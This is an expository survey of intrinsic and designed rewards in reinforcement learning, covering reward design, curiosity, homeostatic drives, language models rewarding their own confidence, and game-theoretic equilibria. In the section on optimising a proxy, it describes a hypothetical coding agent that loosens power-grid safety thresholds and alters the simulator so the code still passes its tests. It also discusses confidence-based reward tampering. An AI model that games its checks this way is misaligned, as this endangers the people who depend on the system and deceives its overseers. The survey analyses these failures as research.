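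They tested this in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, where a bird looks for a worm. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. From some positions the bird must plan eight steps ahead to see that it will get a worm, and a bird that can't plan that far moves at random.

The internal reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for repeating what it did a step ago and 0.9 for something it last did ten steps ago, so the bird searches systematically. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best weights on worms and the bonus at each planning depth. The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, since it acted at random anyway, or to one that planned at least eight steps ahead. At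 depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

Other experiments imposed different limits. In one, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when they were on the same square. In another, it couldn't distinguish two squares inside a dark room. In a third, its model didn't account for a fan that always blew the bird away from the worm. The table shows how many worms the bird ate per 1,000 steps.

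| | Hidden worms | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Designer's reward | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best internal reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Benchmark | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The benchmark for hidden worms is an agent that remembers where it has looked. The benchmark for the others is the best agent that walks around the difficult squares.

When the worms were hidden, the bird did much worse with the designer's reward than by moving at random. It presumably kept returning to where it had once found a worm, the one place where the next worm never appears. The recency bonus sent it elsewhere, although its model still couldn't predict where the worms were.

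In the dark room, a bird with the designer's reward kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions had recently been wrong, so it went around the room. The reward also included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, because a new bird's predictions are bad everywhere. A single set of rounded weights worked almost as well as the best ones in both the dark room and the world with the fan. Two small grids are not much evidence, but the result is encouraging because searching for a new reward in every environment would take a lot of computation.

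An internal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. An agent that lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn, but wouldn't have enough time left to make learning worthwhile. The best reward for such an agent rewards eating worms and penalises eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward penalises eating worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

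A reward that suits a weak agent may therefore be bad for a stronger one. If the agent with the penalty for fish lived for a million steps, its reward would still favor eating worms.

Sorg compares this with an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels about fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid of a snake after learning it is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so fearing all snakes may have served our ancestors better than fearing only the dangerous ones.

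### Adjusting the reward during the agent's life

Testing thousands of rewards over whole lifetimes is slow. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjust the reward while the agent is running. The agent plans with its internal reward and chooses actions at random, with higher probability for actions that look better in its planning. When the agent receives the designer's reward, the method changes the internal reward to make the agent's recent choices more likely.

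For example, suppose a bird that looks one step ahead gives its recency bonus a weight θ, and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(θφ(a)), where φ(a) is the bonus. It has two options. One is neglected and has a bonus of 0.9, and the other was chosen recently and has a bonus of 0. If θ starts at 0, the bird chooses each half the time. The log-probability of a choice changes with θ at a rate equal to the bonus for that choice minus the average bonus. This rate is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 for the neglected option and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 for the other. If the bird chooses the neglected option and finds a worm, the method adds 0.45 times the step size to θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.045, and the bird becomes slightly more likely to choose neglected options. If it had found the worm by repeating its recent choice, θ would have fallen by the same amount.

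The full method also gives credit to earlier choices and differentiates through several steps of planning. The computation it needs per step is proportional to that of the agent's own planning. Sorg and colleagues prove that it converges, but like other methods that improve by small steps, it may settle on a reward that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea from planning agents to agents that adjust their policies directly. The agent learns from the sum of the task's reward and a learned intrinsic reward. The method then calculates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the agent's latest update, and changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have earned more of the task's reward.

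### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses just to speed up learning, and these can backfire. Sorg recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to avoid this. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

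F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯.

The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a final term, which is 0 if the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change which policy is best.

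On the nine-square floor, let the potential be −0.1 for each move that separates the robot from the door. The robot starts four moves away, so Φ(s₀) = −0.4, and the bonus adds 0.4 to the return of every route to the door. The direct route now has a return of about 1.26 and the tour of all nine squares about 1.10, so the gap is still 0.16, as it was without any bonus. The earlier bonus for unvisited squares gave the tour a higher return than the direct route, but this one can't. It still helps the robot learn, because the first step towards the door immediately earns 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.115.

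The best reward in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment penalizes the agent on every step when it is thirsty, so it is not a potential-based bonus. A potential-based bonus would reward the agent for drinking and take the reward back when thirst returned, but it would not penalize the agent for staying thirsty.

Potential-based shaping keeps the designer from accidentally changing the best policy, but that guarantee matters less if the agent will never find that policy. Eric Wiewiora showed that, for Q-learning and many similar algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. This gives the agent a head start, but it can't make a bird with a permanently faulty model avoid the dark room once learning has replaced those estimates. Sorg found that for some agents and environments, the best potential-based reward does worse than the best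 unrestricted reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on Singh and colleagues' framework but replaces fitness with a score for how well the trained agent's behaviour follows a written instruction. Its system uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions as code. The system trains a simulated robot on each one, and GPT-5 then uses videos of the results to pick the best reward function and revise it. The cycle repeats five times.

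In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with both hands. An early reward led it to lean on the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected this in the video and rewrote the code so that moving the package forward earned nothing unless both hands were touching it.

Lee and colleagues compare their system with Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using training statistics but not videos. "Success" means the robot achieved the final goal. "Alignment" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the instruction.

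| | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rewards written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, the new system succeeded 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, and the human-written rewards succeeded 8 per cent of the time. With Eureka, the robot sometimes threw the package to the target. The alignment scores come from another language model, GPT-4.1, so a system that revises its rewards to suit one model's judgments may have an advantage when a related model does the scoring. But the difference between pushing a package and throwing it is clear without those scores.

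Retraining a robot after every change to its reward is expensive, and trying out bad rewards in medicine or public health may be dangerous. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a language model, Gemini 3, could write a good reward without trials. They used simulated tasks that already had a "true" reward, and measured how similarly that reward and Gemini's ranked 500 courses of events. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

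Asking a language model directly for a reward was unreliable. For one objective in giving insulin to diabetes patients, the model scored 0.27 with a realistic description of what mattered and 0.21 with a very detailed description based on the true reward's code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead had language models first agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition. A model then compared imagined outcomes described by those features, and the system calculated the weights that would explain its choices. This raised the insulin scores to 0.85 and 0.84. But with the realistic description of one traffic objective, the method scored about 0, while asking directly scored 0.27.

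Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want a reward that ranks events as the designer would, whereas Lee and colleagues want one that produces good behaviour after training. The best reward for the hungry, thirsty agent meets the second standard but not the first, since it can rank a life with plenty of water above one with slightly more food, even though the designer cares only about food.

### Optimising a proxy

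As an agent becomes more capable, its designer gains less by giving it an internal reward that differs from her own, so her own reward is the obvious choice. But she may be unable to write that reward down, and then the agent has to optimise a proxy for it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a very capable agent pursues a reward that differs from what its designer wants. The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and are fixed in advance. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't do this much damage, because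 it would struggle to get any change accepted.

The designer can add a rule against tampering with the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to rule out in advance. They prove a lower limit on how much information about the true reward r* the proxy r̂ must contain to keep the expected result above a safety threshold V:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ ε).

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. ε is roughly how well things would go, by the true reward, if the agent optimised something unrelated to it. D measures how far apart V and ε are, in bits:

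D(V ‖ ε) = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂[(1 − V)/(1 − ε)].

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and only one group turns out to be attainable, the agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the designer must have given a good outcome the highest proxy reward in most of the million groups.

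If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers because they think ε is tiny in a complex world. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

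That conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but the clusters are still independent of one another. Human preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to blackouts in one city will probably object to them in another, whatever else differs. The theorem formalises how a capable agent could turn a small omission into a disaster, but it doesn't prove that real proxies need an impossible amount of information.

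Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Their limited agent chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless starting distribution).

When λ is 0, the agent keeps the starting distribution, and as λ grows it behaves more like the unrestricted optimiser. If some harmless policies are better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ will let the agent do better than it would with no information. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version during training. The theorem doesn't give a safe upper limit for λ, and a small λ also limits how much good the agent can do.

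Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to keep correcting the proxy as the agent acts. The designer then needn't foresee every failure, but she has to prevent the agent from influencing the corrections. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent learns its reward as it acts, because it can influence what it learns.

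## Are curiosity, bodily needs and self-chosen goals the agent's own?

Some internal rewards depend on facts about the agent, such as what it can already predict, how hungry it is or how confident it is in its answer. We can test whether a reward does by having two agents do the same thing in the same state of the outside world. If differences between the agents can make their rewards differ, the reward isn't a fact about the environment alone. The standard framework also allows the state to include an agent's hunger and memory, but this test has to leave them out. Otherwise, two agents in the same state would always have the same hunger and memory, and the test couldn't show whether the reward depends on them.

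### Curiosity as prediction error

Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents that predicted their next observation and received a reward in proportion to how wrong they were:

reward = distance between prediction and observation.

Suppose one square of the nine-square floor has a lamp that is always on, which we write as 1. A robot that has never been there predicts 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.5, while a robot that has learned the lamp is always on predicts 1 and gets a reward of 0. Both see the same lamp from the same square, so the difference in reward comes from what they know.

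This reward can produce skilled behaviour on its own. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, without showing them the score. With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a half-demolished wall is harder to predict than a new one, so the agent kept the ball in play and earned points as a by-product. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, neither was rewarded for winning, and their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

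Curiosity rewards can distract an agent when part of its environment is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the last one. The agent never reached it without a curiosity reward, but usually learned to with one. They then added a television that changed channel at random whenever the agent pressed a button. The agent couldn't predict the next channel, so it could earn curiosity reward without exploring, and learning slowed drastically.

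### Curiosity as learning progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains that the 1990 design optimistically assumed a large error meant the predictor was about to improve. His 1991 design rewarded the improvement instead of the error. The agent should then find both a screen of white noise and a permanently dark room boring, because it can't learn to predict the noise any better and has nothing left to learn about the room. Different observers can find different things interesting, and each loses interest in something once it has learned it.

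The simplest version compares the predictor's error on an observation before and after it learns from that observation:

reward = error before the update − error after the update.

But this version can still reward noise. Suppose each visit moves the robot's prediction a fifth of the way towards what it sees. At the steady lamp, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.68, so the rewards start at 0.1 and 0.08 and shrink towards 0. At a lamp that is on or off at random, the error averages 0.5 whatever the robot predicts. Each update removes a fifth of the error on that one observation, so the reward keeps averaging 0.1 even though the robot learns nothing. Schmidhuber's 1991 system instead learned to forecast how much its predictor would change in the long run. Noise pushes the predictor up and down, but these changes largely cancel over time.

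*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) proposes subtracting the error that would remain no matter how long the agent trained. The random lamp is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the steady lamp is worth 0.5 to an agent that is new to it. The agent can't know the remaining error in advance, so a second network learns to estimate it.

They tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the agent's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps.

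| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of its location, as judged by a neural network | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated minimum | 1.86 |
| Error above the true minimum | 1.74 |

An agent that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the one that sought prediction error learned nothing useful about the predictable half. One-step progress did much better, but still worse than random movement. Random movement works well here because the grid has no walls to keep an agent out of the predictable half. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tried their method in a more complicated environment.

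### Hunger and thirst

Curiosity about a lamp disappears once the agent knows the lamp, but hunger returns however well an animal knows its food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive a reward from such needs. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the level the body tries to maintain. The animal's drive is

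D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D.

With food as the only need, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the food shortfall. Here is what the same two-unit meal is worth to four animals.

| Shortfall before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

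The last animal overshoots its set point, so the meal is a punishment. If the exponents were n = m = 1, the first two animals would both get a reward of 2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1, which also means that one unmet need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the first animal is as short of water as it is of food, eating lowers its drive from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the meal is worth 11.5 instead of 20.

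Real animals respond to such changes quickly. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. Those tested after eating ran more slowly straight away, without first having to discover that food had become less rewarding.

Rewarding reductions in drive may sound different from keeping the body near its set points, but Keramati and Gutkin prove that the same policy is best for both, as long as the animal discounts the future. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted rewards add up to

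(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + ⋯ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + ⋯).

The animal can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping future drives low. With γ = 1, only the first and last drives would count, and an animal could starve for a month without reducing its return if it ate well at the end. The discounted return partly answers Hamidi and Deacon's doubt that maximising a reward can represent a need to stay within bounds, but in the formula a lethal level differs from an uncomfortable one only in degree.

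A changing need can also change a game, even when the protocol and the players stay the same. Suppose the money table pays in units of food, which the players must eat, and both players have the same shortfall. With a shortfall of 10, a player whose partner cooperates gets 91 from cooperating and 96 from defecting. If her partner defects, she gets 51 from cooperating and 64 from defecting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shortfall of 7, a player whose partner cooperates gets 49 from cooperating and 48 from defecting, because defecting brings her 8 units of food, which is more than she needs. If her partner defects, she gets 33 from cooperating and 40 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium alongside mutual defection.

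The reward also depends on what the animal senses. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and feel to estimate how much an outcome will help meet the body's needs, and computes the reward from that estimate. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

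### Goals that the agent picks

The agent in Gershman's model picks one state g as its goal, so it needs a way to compare possible goals. If it chose the goal with the highest expected return, it would keep picking the nearest reachable one. Gershman proposes that it should instead look for outcomes that are better than expected.

Let V be the return the agent would really get by pursuing g, and V̂ its current estimate of that return. At each step, its reward prediction error is

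δ = reward + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the present state).

The discounted sum of these errors is the expected prediction error, U. The intermediate estimates cancel, as they did for potential-based bonuses, which leaves

U = V − V̂.

Suppose the goal is two steps away, γ is 0.9 and the agent collects the reward once. Then V = 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent's estimate V̂ is 0.30, U is 0.81 − 0.30 = 0.51. The agent's step-by-step errors give the same result if its estimates stay fixed during the calculation. Say it estimates 0.60 for the next state and 1 for the goal. Its first error is 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.24, its second is 0.9 × 1 − 0.60 = 0.30, and its error at the goal is 0. The discounted sum is 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.51. Once the agent has learned the true value, V̂ is 0.81 and U is 0, so it looks for another goal. An agent that expected 0.95 would have a U of −0.14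 and would avoid going to this goal.

Two agents at the same spot with the same goal can therefore value that goal differently. The agent also isn't vulnerable to the random television the way a prediction-error seeker is. If it reaches a goal only half the time and its estimate reflects that, the good and bad surprises average to 0.

Gershman lists five criteria for a good way of choosing goals. The agent should eventually cover a wide range of goals without cycling among a few. It should prefer goals it can achieve now and move on quickly once it has achieved them. Choosing a goal should reuse what the agent already computes, and the choice shouldn't depend much on which features the modeller includes in the state. The agent should be unable to satisfy itself by self-deception, for example by declaring every state rewarding.

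Expected prediction error resists that trick because the agent gets used to it. If every state gave a reward of 1, the return would be 10. U would be large at first, but it would fall to 0 as the agent came to expect 10. The agent could instead try not to learn. If its estimate stayed at 0.30, the same trip would be worth 0.51 every time. Gershman replies that slow learning reduces value, but value counts separately only in a second version of the model, which gives weight α to V and 1 − α to U:

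αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

This version weakens the first defence. With α = 0.1, an agent that made every state rewarding would keep a score of 1 even after it had learned to expect the reward, whereas the unfamiliar goal two steps away scores only 0.54. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α and hence in how prone they are to self-deception. Restricting the agent to one goal state at a time prevents it from making every state rewarding, but this protection comes from the restriction rather than from the first defence.

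The proposal is theoretical, and Gershman says it is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". Its support comes from existing psychology research. In one experiment, researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach of four- and five-year-olds and others so high that the children had to jump. Children asked to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while children invited to play preferred to jump. This result fits the idea that an agent picks goals for what it might learn from them, although other theories of play predict it too.

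### Language models that reward themselves

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on rewards that the models compute from their own outputs. Usually, a model learning mathematics gets a reward when its answer matches the correct one. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced this with the model's confidence. At each point in its answer, a model assigns a probability pⱼ to each of the N tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. Its "self-certainty" is the average, over the whole answer, of

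−(1/N) Σ log(N × pⱼ).

With only two possible tokens, this would be 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.22 for 0.8 and 0.2, and about 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. For each problem the model wrote seven answers, and training made the more confident ones more likely. Two models can thus get different rewards for the same answer to the same question, which can't happen when the reward is for being correct.

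The table shows the percentage of test questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly before and after training on mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
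| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for its confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming. An even smaller model improved from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, but it had been producing repetitive text before training, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write a coherent answer.

Longer training can undo these gains. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on self-certainty. All three improved at first and then got worse. In two of them, confidence kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

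*No Free Lunch* (2025) and *PRISM* (2026) help to explain why. The first observes that confidence rewards all measure how much a model concentrates its probability on a single token, and the second that training on them pushes the model to do so. A model can do that by working out the right answer or by becoming certain of a wrong one. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that rewarding confidence is the opposite of most exploration methods, which encourage randomness. A confidence seeker can get stuck in something like Schmidhuber's dark room, rather than in front of the television like a prediction-error seeker.

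Lu and colleagues use confidence more selectively. They sort the tokens of each answer by confidence and compare answers at several levels, from the most confident tokens to the least. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers at enough of these levels, and 0 otherwise. The next table gives average accuracy on 12 tests of mathematics and science.

| Reward during training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
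|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty, best version | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer, best version | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective confidence, final version | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers, best version | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The selective method beat training on correct answers in two of the three models. The "best versions" are those that scored highest on held-out problems during training, and finding them requires correct answers. Stopping self-certainty training in time therefore depends on the outside standard that the method was supposed to replace, while the selective method's final version can be used without this check.

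To increase its reward, a hungry animal has to find food, and a curious robot has to find something it can't yet predict. But a language model rewarded for confidence can increase its reward without any contact with the world, because training adjusts the same probabilities that determine the reward. This comes close to reward tampering, although the model needn't plan it. One precaution is to keep some reward that comes from outside the agent. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), an agent writes guidance for itself at every step. The training method converts this guidance into a number and adds it to the environment reward, with a weight that varies during training.

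### Who wrote the rule?

All of these rewards can differ between two agents in the same situation. But a programmer wrote the formula for self-certainty, and evolution gave animals their hunger. We can write any of these rewards as

r = f(s, a, m),

where s is the state of the outside world, a is the action and m is whatever matters about the agent. Somebody or something other than the agent fixed f. So it seems that only the value of the reward depends on the agent, and the source of the reward lies elsewhere.

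Researchers who design such rewards largely accept this. Schmidhuber argues that designers should build curiosity in from the start, because an agent with limited computing power would use too much of it discovering that curiosity is useful. Barto holds that evolution made eating rewarding because it contributes directly to survival and reproduction, and play rewarding because it contributes indirectly. He therefore thinks extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behavior contributes, with no sharp line between them.

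The agent contributes different things in each case:

| Reward | Fixed in advance | Depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | How to measure error or progress | What it can already predict |
| Bodily needs | Set points and the formula for drive | Its current levels and its estimate of what an outcome will do |
| Self-chosen goals | The rule for comparing goals | Its estimates and the goal it picks |
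| Confidence | How to measure confidence | The probabilities it assigns |

Letting the agent revise f would not remove the objection, because the agent would need a rule for choosing the revision, and somebody would have to supply that rule. Zheng and colleagues' agents, for example, learn their intrinsic reward, but the method adjusts that reward to earn more of the task's reward. For this reason, Gershman doesn't count such learned objectives as truly subjective. The rule for comparing goals in his own model is just as fixed, although it doesn't refer to any outside task.

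A goal can belong to an agent that didn't write the rule that sets it. Otherwise people would have no goals of their own, since nobody designed their own hunger or curiosity. Game theorists likewise treat a payoff as a fact about the player, even if her parents taught her to care about fairness.

The objection also understates how much m can matter. Suppose a factory builds two robots with the same curiosity formula and sends one to a library and the other to a harbour. A month later, the same lighthouse may be worth a great deal to the first and nothing to the second. The programmer chose neither value and couldn't have worked them out from the code, because they depend on what each robot has seen. If the robots swap places, each takes these differences with it. To predict what they will do next, a modeller needs the shared formula and a separate record of what each has learned.

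## Which equilibrium concept fits when players' goals are their own?

When agents with their own goals interact, each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Nash equilibrium already allows for this, because we evaluate each player's strategy by that player's own payoffs. If the players know each other's real payoffs, we can keep using it, as long as we apply it to the game those payoffs define.

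For example, suppose a selfish man plays the money table with an altruistic woman whose payoff is her own dollars plus half of his. His dominant strategy is to defect and hers is to cooperate, so he leaves with $8 and she leaves with $3. Defecting would have earned her $4 but lowered her payoff from 7 to 6. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the only one, though her choice looks like a mistake if judged in dollars.

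We need other equilibrium concepts when players don't know each other's payoffs or have mistaken beliefs about the game. But even when everyone knows the whole game, we can't always treat a contest over a fixed sum of money as zero-sum or add up the players' payoffs, as we could if the payoffs were dollars.

### Payoffs that can't be added

Suppose two people divide $10, and each can share or grab. If both share, they get $5 each. If only one grabs, the grabber gets $6 and the other gets $4. If both grab, a coin toss decides who gets everything. The table shows the average dollars and the payoffs for two people who dislike inequality, with a = b = 0.4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

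| Row player, column player | Average dollars | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, shares | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Grabs, shares | 6, 4 | 5.2, 3.2 |
| Shares, grabs | 4, 6 | 3.2, 5.2 |
| Grabs, grabs | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |

The dollars always add up to 10, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players want only to maximise their average dollars, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and both will grab. Two-player zero-sum games are easy to analyse because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. A player can choose any equilibrium strategy without needing to know which equilibrium the other player has chosen.

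The players who dislike inequality lose that advantage. Both hate the coin toss, because it leaves one of them $10 ahead. The game now has two equilibria without randomisation. In each, one player grabs and the other shares, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which she grabs. If both grab, they get the coin toss. A program that assumes its opponent's loss is always its own gain would misjudge this game.

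Not every change in preferences has this effect. If both players are altruists who value each other's dollars at 50 cents, each still prefers more dollars for herself, because a dollar gained at her partner's expense is still worth a net 50 cents to her.

Adding payoffs together fails for a different reason: each player's scale is arbitrary. In the money table with selfish players, mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff, 7 + 7 = 14. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by 10, mutual cooperation totals 70 + 7 = 77, but the outcome in which she defects alone totals 80 + 3 = 83.

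The Nash equilibrium doesn't change, because it depends only on how each player's own payoffs compare with one another. We can still say that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But to say which outcome is best overall, we need a common measure, such as dollars or a designer's decision about how much each player counts.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

In 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi published a way to analyse games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. Each player has a "type", which specifies her payoffs and may specify her beliefs. She knows her own type but can only assign probabilities to the other players' types. This model is called a Bayesian game, and a player's strategy specifies what each of her possible types will do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type does as well as it can given those probabilities and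 the other players' strategies.

With two players, the expected payoff of action a for a player of type θ is

Σ P(θ′ | θ) × Σ σ(a′ | θ′) × u(a, a′; θ),

where the first sum runs over her partner's possible types θ′ and the second over the partner's actions a′. P(θ′ | θ) is the probability she gives to each type, and σ(a′ | θ′) is the probability that this type chooses a′.

In the money table, suppose some players are selfish and the rest dislike inequality, with a = b = 0.4. A player who dislikes inequality gets 7 from mutual cooperation, 6 from defecting alone, 4 from mutual defection and 1 from cooperating alone. Selfish players always defect. Let q be the proportion of players who dislike inequality, and suppose that all of them cooperate. One of them then gets

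7q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 6q

from cooperating, and

6q + 4 × (1 − q) = 4 + 2q

from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good only if q is at least 3/4.

If q is 0.7, everyone defects. Yet 49 per cent of randomly matched pairs consist of two people who dislike inequality and could sustain mutual cooperation if they knew each other's types. If q is 0.8, players who dislike inequality can sustain cooperation, with an expected payoff of 5.8 instead of 4. Selfish players then average $7.20, because they usually meet someone they can exploit. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and we can't tell from the model which to expect.

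More generally, the threshold for q is (1 + 5a)/(5a + 5b) if b is above 1/5. Disliking being ahead makes cooperation easier, while disliking being behind makes it harder. If a were 2 instead of 0.4, at least 11/12 of players would have to dislike inequality.

The analysis assumes that everyone knows q, knows that the others know it, and so on. That may be reasonable in a market with a long history, but less so when strangers meet in a laboratory.

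### Showing people each other's preferences

In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017) tested how much not knowing other people's preferences matters. They asked 164 people to rank eight pairs of payments, such as €8 for themselves and €3 for somebody else. Each person then played four games made from these pairs, once each and against different opponents. One of the games was the money table, in euros. While playing, 84 people saw only their own rankings, and the other 80 also saw their opponents'.

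Brunner and colleagues then calculated the equilibria from the rankings instead of the euros. They focused on 147 decisions in which the information should have helped, because the player had no dominant strategy but her opponent did. For example, someone who likes mutual cooperation best should still defect in the money table if she can see that her opponent is selfish. Their regression implies that people chose their equilibrium strategy about 29 per cent of the time without the information and 51 per cent with it.

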